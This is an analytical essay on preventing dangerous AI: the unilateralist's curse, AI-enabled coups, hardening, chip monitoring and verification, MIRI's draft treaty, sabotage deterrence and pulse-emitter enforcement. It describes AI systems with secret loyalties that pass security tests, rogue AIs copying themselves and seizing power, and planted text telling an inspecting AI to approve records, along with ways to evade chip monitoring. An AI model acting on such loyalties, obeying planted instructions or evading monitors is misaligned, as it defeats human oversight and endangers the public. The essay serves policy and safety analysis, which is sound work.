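If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It rises to 65% with ten actors and 88% with twenty, even though each actor is just as careful.

The mathematical model behind this treats each actor's estimate as the act's true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, measured in standard deviations of the error. A single actor then has about a 16% chance of overestimating the act enough to go ahead, and with five actors the chance that at least one does is about 58%. If the act is half as harmful, the chance with five actors rises to 84%. Mistakes are therefore most likely when an act is only moderately bad, because a smaller error is enough to make somebody go ahead.

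In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI company that acts out of fear of a rival could also overestimate the threat.

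Actors can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, though they may still disagree, and some evidence is dangerous to share. Each can also require a higher estimated benefit before acting, because if nobody else has acted, their own estimate is probably too high. In one version of the model, the best rule for two actors is to wait until the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54, and for four actors until it exceeds 1. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, these *rational unilateralists* largely escape the curse. But they need to know roughly how many others could act and how the others reason, and secretive AI companies may know neither.

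A vote works better where people can hold one. If the five actors with a 10% error rate follow the majority, they carry out the harmful act only 0.9% of the time, because at least three have to be wrong together. This figure assumes their errors are independent. If all five take advice from the same AI model and always err together, the chance of a harmful act is 10% with or without a vote.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. If only those able to carry out the act can vote, the vote excludes everyone who never acquired the means because they thought the act was a bad idea, as well as the people who would live with the result. National law doesn't solve this, because each government can still act alone, and the most optimistic one then decides for the rest.

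Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem. If five governments each have a veto, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, they will block it about 41% of the time. The UN Security Council's five permanent members each have a veto over its decisions. Critch's pivotal process could fail because of a single major power if it needs all of them to agree. Most hardening avoids this problem, because a hospital that refuses to repair its software doesn't stop another hospital from repairing its own.

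*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that society has often benefited from people who acted without its consent. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. Ellsberg's leak also differs from a pivotal act. He gave himself up and stood trial, and the public could judge the documents for itself, but a trial could not undo the release of self-copying machines into the open air.

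The model also assumes that all the actors want only what is good for the world. An AI company would profit if its rivals were gone, which gives it an extra motive to believe that they are dangerous.

### An AI loyal to a small group

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. People who stage a coup have always needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI could remove the need for that help, and the report describes three ways it might happen:

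- A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person.
- The leaders of an AI company build in a secret loyalty. Their systems pass every security test, then obey the leaders when it matters, for example after an army has put the AI in its robots.
- A few insiders have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and they use it to gather power until nobody can stop them.

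A pivotal act in its usual form requires much of what this report warns about, because a small group has exclusive use of an obedient system that can overpower all the group's rivals. If the AI simply obeyed its operators, only their restraint would guard against a coup. If its developers trained it to refuse illegal attacks, it would also refuse to melt other people's chips. The developers would then have to build in an exception, and whoever controlled that exception could use it for other purposes.

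Backers of a pivotal act hope for a corrigible AI, one that accepts human correction. Building one would be a technical success but also a political danger, because so much depends on which humans can correct it. One safeguard would be to require approval from several institutions that don't trust one another, although they couldn't enforce a veto once the system was strong enough to defy them.

A human coup could also help a rogue AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argues that the coup's leaders would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily have other people supervise it while it did so. That would give a misaligned system an excellent chance to take power for itself. The commenter grants that a successful coup would be some evidence that AI systems obey their users.

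Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Much of this suits the hardening plan, which already calls for many institutions and several developers. The plan would still be exposed to secret loyalties if most institutions chose the same model, because the AI in hospitals, banks and ministries could then secretly serve one company's leaders.

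*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared access to AI is automatically safe, and that the result depends on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, and the limits institutions impose. Under widely shared access, many local officials with loyal AI systems could each abuse their power over a smaller number of people.

### Hardening by the same standard

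Defenders have to obey laws that attackers ignore. A rogue AI can hack servers, pay helpers with stolen money and lie to people. A defensive AI has a legal owner who is responsible for what it does. In the United States, a company that traces an attack to someone else's computer generally may not break into that computer to stop the attack, even if the owner is another victim. It can block the traffic and ask the owner or the police to act.

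Defenders also have advantages that an outlaw lacks. They can borrow money, hire staff openly, speak to the public with some credibility and ask the authorities for help. It is uncertain whether these advantages make up for the restrictions. The answer may depend on speed, because an AI can copy itself to a new server long before a judge reads a warrant application.

Governments can allow defenders to do more without giving them unlimited authority. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission but without asking the owners, removed malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software. The court's involvement provided some accountability. But the operation covered only computers in the United States, since a judge in Texas can't authorise the FBI to clean a server in Brazil.

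The people who proposed the single domain theorem compare a defensive AI to a private security firm, a police force, an army, a secret service or a sovereign ruler. A hospital's AI is like a private guard, who may lock the doors and remove intruders but may not search the neighbours' houses. A police AI could do more, under rules that voters can change. An AI that answered to no political leadership would need its own democratic mandate, and it is unclear whether people would ever give it one. As a government relaxes the law for defensive AI, hardening comes closer to the unchecked power that its supporters wanted to avoid.

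Even with an excellent police force, an AI or its owners might gather enormous power by legal means such as trading, lobbying and buying companies. Defenders who obey the law could do little about this until legislators changed the law, and by then the legislators might depend on the company they were trying to restrain.

Private companies also decide who gets protection first, as Anthropic did when it chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview. A company may legally choose its customers, and holding back a dangerous model can be the right decision. But a small hospital abroad had no say and has nobody to appeal to, even though attackers may turn to it because better-known targets are now harder to hit. The company could publish its criteria and let an outside body hear complaints. Governments could also pay for access for organisations that companies have no commercial reason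 to help.

Monitoring is the part of hardening that can do the most harm to the people it protects. To spot a rogue agent, a bank or cloud company has to examine activity on its systems, including some of its customers' private business. Health officials learn very little about any one resident from testing a whole city's sewage, but they may learn a good deal from testing a single building's. An election authority that uses AI to flag manipulative messages could start to flag its critics. Even if each of these programmes is legal and has a sensible purpose, a later government could combine their records to track its opponents.

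Defenders can reduce this risk by collecting less. A cloud company can look for signs that a program is copying itself without reading customers' documents, and can delete the records after a few weeks unless an alert justifies keeping them. Courts can require a warrant before anyone connects an alert to a named person. News organisations and social media companies can attach a warning to a suspicious message and still let people read it. These limits will make some attacks harder to detect, so the people being monitored should have a say in how strict the limits are.

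## How monitoring and control of AI chips would work

A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI project has to find it first, whereas a hospital can repair its software without knowing who is building dangerous AI. Under most proposals, the government would find the project through its chips. Chip enforcement means finding unauthorised uses of AI chips and stopping them, with measures ranging from fines to physical destruction.

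People can copy code, data and research papers in seconds, but chips have to be made in factories. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. These companies don't control the entire supply, since China's Huawei designs its own chips. Training a leading model is also hard to hide, because it takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months in a building with heavy cooling and a large power supply.

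A data centre training a medical model looks the same from the outside as one training a model to design weapons, so monitoring has to establish what the chips did as well as where they are.

### Shavit's 2023 proposal

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for catching forbidden training runs. It has three parts:

1. Authorities record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow every later sale, so nobody can build up a secret stock.
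2. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) copies the piece of the AI model in its memory and computes a hash. This is a short code that changes if the data changes, and nobody can work back from it to the data. The owner keeps the copy, and the firmware stores the hash where the owner can't alter it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that would have led to that piece of the model. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors need a cheaper test of whether a transcript is genuine.

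Inspectors then examine chips picked at random. They check the serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering. If a share q of the chips carry evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that s checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^s

Big training runs leave evidence on many chips, so inspectors can expose them by checking a modest sample. If 1% of the chips carry evidence, checking 230 of them gives a 90% chance of finding some, however many chips there are in total. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

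He presented this as a set of open problems rather than a finished design. The firmware could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might never get the new firmware.

### Registering chips and locating them

US officials can tell from export licences and shipping records which chips companies sold, but not which chips each site holds today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Officials could then pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, which would be difficult if the chip were secretly in another country. Nobody yet checks exports this way, but data centres already swap out faulty chips, so an occasional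 request should not disrupt them much.

A cheaper method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Unusually fast connections can still make the chip seem closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet delays. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), this kind of timing located one chip to within 79 kilometres where servers were close together and another to within 298 kilometres where they were sparse. That may be precise enough to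 identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

A smuggler with good equipment might extract the secret key and leave a decoy to answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program picked out the right chip among 24 Nvidia H200s in 98.8% of single attempts, and every time when it used the better of two attempts. But each attempt takes about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who made the program 0.1% faster would gain almost three milliseconds, enough to hide a move of nearly 300 kilometres.

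Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would check location. The software covers only chips whose owners have installed it. Smugglers won't install it, so officials need a registry to identify chips that are not reporting.

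### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors compare serial numbers on site with the records. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro put manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to stand in for real ones already shipped to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check people's credentials and make sure the machines work.

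Live video costs less than a visit, but AI can now fake a live feed. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald suggest constant location checks, occasional video, and visits where the risk is high or something looks wrong. These methods all work best at sites that inspectors know about. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities.

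### Establishing what a cluster did

Inspectors can't rely on a data centre operator's own list of jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the operator could split one forbidden run into many innocent-looking entries, so inspectors need evidence the operator can't fake.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway removes places where someone could hide a message, such as the exact timing of data packets. It sends inspectors hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and check that it gives the same result.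 If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

The gateway is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would prevent the results of secret work inside the cluster from leaving by cable, but it would not stop the work itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

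*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check a large cluster of AI chips. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until there is much more research and testing. Whistleblower programmes could start now, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling with 10 to 30% of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

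### Limiting and disabling chips

Firmware can restrict what a chip does. Nvidia has used it to slow cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. In 2024 James Petrie proposed AI chips that would do a set amount of work for each licence and then stop until they received another. In one version of Shavit's system, a chip pauses after each snapshot until an outside server confirms receipt, so whoever runs the server could stop the chip by withholding confirmation. Designers could also restrict the connections between chips, so that a few could work together but thousands could not.

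No US law requires a remote off switch. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement through one, though who should have the power to order a shutdown is a political question. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would instead have inspectors confirm that chips whose use nobody can verify stay off. This needs little technology, since inspectors can see that a chip isn't running if it is stacked on a table instead of mounted in a server rack.

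| Step | In use by December 2026 | Tested or demonstrated | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Export licences and shipping records | | A central registry, random return requests |
| Locating chips | Nvidia's tool, on some chips | Hardware fingerprints | A legal duty for exported AI chips |
| Inspecting sites | Visits by officials and by Nvidia | Remote video, in nuclear inspection | Accredited private auditors |
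| Establishing use | Checks on customers, operators' own records | Parts of the cryptography | Snapshots of models, gateways on all cables |
| Limiting chips | Firmware limits on some graphics chips | | Expiring licences, remote shutdown of AI chips |

### US law in late 2026

US export controls for years mainly restricted where chips could be shipped, so a Chinese company could rent abroad the chips it was not allowed to import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote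 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so the company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among them.

Exporters also need licences to export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The same rule repeals a control on exporting model weights that the government never enforced, so a foreign buyer may find it easier to get a finished model than the chips to train one.

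Congress was close to going further in early December. Its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March did not require a remote off switch, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported.
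- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The government had allowed some sales of the older H200, but Nvidia says it has stopped making them.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by foreign firms such as ASML.

These measures are meant to keep computing power away from rival countries. They would not stop a reckless developer in the United States from buying as many chips as it can afford. Some of the tools, such as registries and location checks, could still serve a wider agreement later, because they work the same way whatever rule they support.

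### How many chips a dangerous run would need

Suppose a government bans unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations, the size at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

With their servers and cooling, 29,000 H100s would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which the local power company would almost certainly notice. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, meaning the total number of operations that AI chips perform in a training run. If training efficiency triples each year, training a model of the same ability will take one twenty-seventh of the compute after three years. About 1,100 chips would then be enough, and they would draw around 1.5 megawatts, no more than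 many ordinary industrial sites.

The assumed speed is realistic for an H100. Shavit gives the chip's peak as about 10^15 operations a second, and Meta reported reaching 38 to 43% of the peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The assumption is too low for current chips. Nvidia rates its B200 at a little over twice the H100's speed, so about 13,000 B200s could do the run.

Tripling each year is also close to published estimates, but these vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

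| Efficiency gain per year | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of Ho's interval) | 4,900 |
| 2.8 times (Ho's central estimate) | 1,300 |
| 3 times | 1,100 |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess) | 450 |
| 5.3 times (fast end of Ho's interval) | 200 |

Small training runs may benefit less. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement in training efficiency came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. But AI now does part of the research that makes training more efficient, which could speed up further improvement.

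If the central figures hold, a limit based on ability becomes much harder to enforce within a few years. By Shavit's figures, scaled to the run in this example, inspectors would need to check about 7,600 of the world's ten million chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching it. To have the same chance of catching the version three years later, they would need to check about 206,000. The 750 chips in the November export rule could finish that later run in under five months. The largest runs of the day would still be easy to find, but a government worried about a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering its limit and end up inspecting more universities and ordinary businesses.

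### What monitoring could miss

Developers don't have to keep all their chips in one place. If they divided 1,100 chips among ten sites, each site would have only 110. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to train a model on separate groups of chips that exchange about 500 times less data than usual. The next year the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the limit in the example, so the method may not work as well for the largest models.

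Smugglers can also supply enough chips for a small run. US senators cite reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $100 million buys 2,500 chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, describes smuggling routes through shell companies, research projects and neighbouring countries. Tighter controls on new sales don't recover chips already in a warehouse. Those chips matter less as newer ones get faster, but better training methods make each old chip more useful.

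A rule about training can also miss what people do with a finished model. Developers now get better answers from the same model by letting it work on a problem for longer, and they can run many copies at once. Someone who steals the weights skips the large training run. Shavit acknowledges that people can copy a trained model without being detected and run it on ordinary graphics cards. A gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed could record how a large data centre uses its models, but not what somebody does with a small model at home. Shavit opposes extending hardware monitoring to personal computers because that would mean policing what private citizens do on them.

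### The costs of being inspected

A company's training records contain its most valuable secrets, and an inspector could leak them to a competitor or a foreign government. Inspections could then spread the methods they were meant to control. Shavit suggests removing the storage from a server and taking the chip to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. Inspectors would still need a way to check the records.

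A remote off switch creates a different danger because hospitals and banks will depend on AI chips too, and a hacker who stole the switch's keys could shut down thousands of organisations at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power, so they would limit it to operations that use thousands of chips for months. That limit protects small users but exempts the efficient run in the example.

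The new safeguards also add work for honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that clients who had already passed background checks now face a new layer of compliance. He supports the safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

### Jobs for modestly aligned AI

Much of this work is tedious checking. Avellar and Grunewald would have language models compare licences, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. The models could list each mismatch, with the conflicting passages, for an official to investigate.

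AI might also check a company's records without exposing its secrets. A human inspector can't forget what she has read, but the company and the inspectors could put an AI they both accept inside a sealed facility, let it read the records, and erase its memory afterwards. It could send out only "yes" or "no" answers to questions agreed in advance. Even 3,200 such answers contain at most 400 bytes, far too little to carry a model's weights. The answers could still reveal a short secret, such as an important training setting, so the company needs a say in the questions.

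The company could insert text in its records that instructs the AI inspecting them to approve them. The AI shouldn't be a copy of the model it is inspecting, for the same reason that METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol weakened its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors can first test the AI on records with planted violations. If the AI reports a violation in a real inspection, people should examine the evidence before anyone switches off a chip.

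## When chip enforcement becomes a pivotal act

Inspecting a chip and melting it are plainly different acts, but there are many steps between them. A government can list chips, inspect them, switch them off, sabotage them or bomb them, and it can do any of this alone or with others. At some point the work stops being hardening, and further along it starts to look like the drastic plan. Six tests help to locate those points:

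- **Target or project.** Does the measure protect something that a dangerous AI might attack, or does it stop somebody's project?
- **Consent.** Did the people and governments it affects agree to it?
- **Trigger.** Who can set it off, and who can refuse?
- **Reversal.** Can people undo a mistake?
- **Judgement.** Does one AI system decide what is dangerous?
- **Reach.** Does the measure cover the whole world?

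The first test shows where hardening ends, because hardening by definition stops nobody's project. The other five show how close an enforcement measure is to a pivotal act.

Arbital treats a world government that monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline pivotal act, but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that monitoring matters only if somebody acts on the findings, and only while the government lasts. Arbital's definition doesn't specify who performs the act or with whose permission, so an agreement among governments could have a pivotal result but otherwise have little in common with a swarm of chip-melting machines.

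### A voluntary register

In the mildest case, owners voluntarily list their chips' serial numbers and locations in a shared register. The register mainly makes other measures possible, since both inspecting and bombing chips require knowing where they are. It isn't a pivotal act, because it stops no one's project and owners can leave if they change their minds. It isn't quite hardening either, because it doesn't protect any target itself.

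*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects voluntary registration as too weak. Some owners will refuse, and even willing governments won't trust one another. China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding chips. A high registration rate can also be misleading, because the danger depends on the number of unregistered chips. If owners registered 95% of ten million chips, the other 500,000 would still be enough for 17 simultaneous training runs of 29,000 chips each.

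### An agreed halt, with inspections and force

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits are strict:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
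- Governments ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, lets developers train it outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

The research ban is there because the other two limits would soon fail without it. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 needs about five years to train a model with 10^24 operations. But if training efficiency triples each year, then after three years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 67 days. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2.

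Enforcing the ban would mean watching people as well as chips. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that do similar research. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

The draft requires less agreement for the use of force than for an inspection. Inspecting a suspected site needs approval from an Executive Council, whose first two members, the United States and China, each have a veto. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But under Article XII, any single member state with credible evidence of a forbidden project may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons,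 stop once the threat is over and annex no territory. The Council reviews the attack afterwards.

Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 10% chance of misreading the evidence. If both must approve an inspection, they will fail to inspect a real violator 19% of the time. If either may strike alone, an innocent site faces a 19% chance of attack. Requiring both to approve a strike would cut that chance to 1%, but they would then fail to stop 19% of real violators. By requiring joint approval for inspections but not for strikes, the draft accepts a higher risk of missed inspections and a higher risk of mistaken bombings, even though a mistaken bombing is much worse than a mistaken inspection.

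The drafters reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that written conditions make the threat clearer and its abuse easier to recognise. That is a fair reason to write the conditions down, but the review looks weaker. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself.

The agreement also rests on limited consent. Governments choose whether to join, but afterwards the Council can amend the text for everyone. A member can leave with a year's notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. States that never joined are still subject to Protective Actions, and under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A country could therefore lose a data centre to an air strike over a training run that its own laws allow.

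The drafters admit that a halt would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a gap in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. According to the paper, a decision to halt also depends on two claims that the book argues for far less fully, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it is needed now.

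The draft is also weaker now than when it was written. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its drafters did not think it was obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. OpenAI has since released a model that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. A halt signed now would probably also have to control how people use finished models, which the drafters expected to require more invasive monitoring.

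### Sabotage as a deterrent

States might stop one another's AI projects without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang.

They argue that a rival with superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and that everyone may die if it loses control. Other states will therefore disable the project before it succeeds. If every government expects this, none should start such a project. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat alone might lead countries to police their own developers.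 The arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to damage it. Governments could deliberately make both easier.

Many of these weapons also appear in Article XII, but here the target has not consented and no council reviews the attack.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the plan with seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first problem it finds is with the red line, the point at which a state would attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. Developers will approach that point in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. METR's study of Anthropic fits this worry, since it found much faster progress at a company where people still run the research. A foreign government would see less than METR did. It could demand inspections and threaten sabotage if the rival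 refused, but without inspections it couldn't tell when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is greater than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge.

The other main problem is that sabotage usually only delays a project. By MIRI's account, the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips at the start of a 100-day training run, and the developer replaced none, the run would finish about 12 days late. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. A government that expects to win or lose everything won't give up over a short delay, so its rival would have to threaten something worse, such as a wider war.

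Two other critiques concern what governments believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some of them may not. It grants, however, that a race towards AGI also makes escalation more likely. Wildeford doubts the whole plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and his colleague Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

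In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most of these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without their plan. They say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a vague red line can work. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. A state that keeps racing has to spend money protecting its data centres, which slows it down.

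The power grid comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices when a country loses its electricity, while automated research happens inside a building and looks much like ordinary work. The argument about the race is better, because states may turn to sabotage whatever anybody recommends. Rules that make such attacks more predictable would then be useful even if they couldn't prevent superintelligence.

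The two proposals are also closer than their titles suggest, since both would end up with inspections backed by force. MIRI wants an earlier red line that outsiders can see, such as the construction of chip factories or large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will push rivals into accepting inspections, and that deterrence can grow into a verified agreement. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the agreement or the threat should come first.

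### Pulse emitters in many hands

Critch's "AI immune system" has two parts. The first, making the internet much more secure, is hardening. The second is a network of devices that would use an electromagnetic pulse to burn out electronics wherever equipment appeared to be running a rogue AI. This is enforcement, no matter how many countries and companies build it.

Yudkowsky's questions in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* apply to this second part. He asked who would run the emitters, what violence countries would face if they refused to be monitored, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. Critch had not proposed the dictatorship that Yudkowsky described, but he had not explained who would run the network.

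A commenter who builds hardware and software systems worried more about false alarms. They thought a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile at a harmless computer. If the launcher were in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia, a software error could cause an attack on a nuclear power.

The commenter then sketched a safer design. Many separate machines would examine internet traffic and could send only short alerts in a fixed format to an isolated central computer. A person would review every alert before anyone acted. A hacker who took over one of the machines could still send a false alert about any place he chose. If the reviewer believed it, the hacker could use the network to destroy that place. The detector could also misread the traffic without being hacked.

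Another commenter argued that every way of building the detector has a serious flaw. An imprecise detector with a low threshold will shut down computers everywhere, and one with a high threshold will miss the rogue AI. A precise detector either relies on updates, which an attacker could exploit, or has to get a very hard task right with no later corrections.

Even a very good detector would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose the network watches ten billion devices and wrongly flags each one once in a billion days on average. That produces ten false alarms a day, which a team of reviewers could investigate properly. If the rate were once in a million days, there would be 10,000 a day. The reviewers would have to hurry, and the operators would be tempted to let the machine decide.

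### What a defender of distributed enforcement can answer

A supporter of Critch's general approach can answer much of this by giving up parts of his example. Each country could run the equipment on its own territory, under its own laws, and send only warnings abroad. This would require no world government and would remove the risk of an American missile hitting Russia by mistake. The first response to an alarm could be to cut a computer's power or internet connection, which its owner can restore within minutes if the alarm was false. Two institutions with detectors from different developers would have to agree before anyone did permanent damage.

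These changes make enforcement slower and leave gaps. A rogue AI might copy itself to another country while officials are still comparing evidence. One defender of pivotal acts objected that extra steps and participants can doom a plan that has to work quickly. A defender of distributed enforcement can reply that the extra steps also stop people from acting on a false alarm. Which matters more depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm an AI can do during a review.

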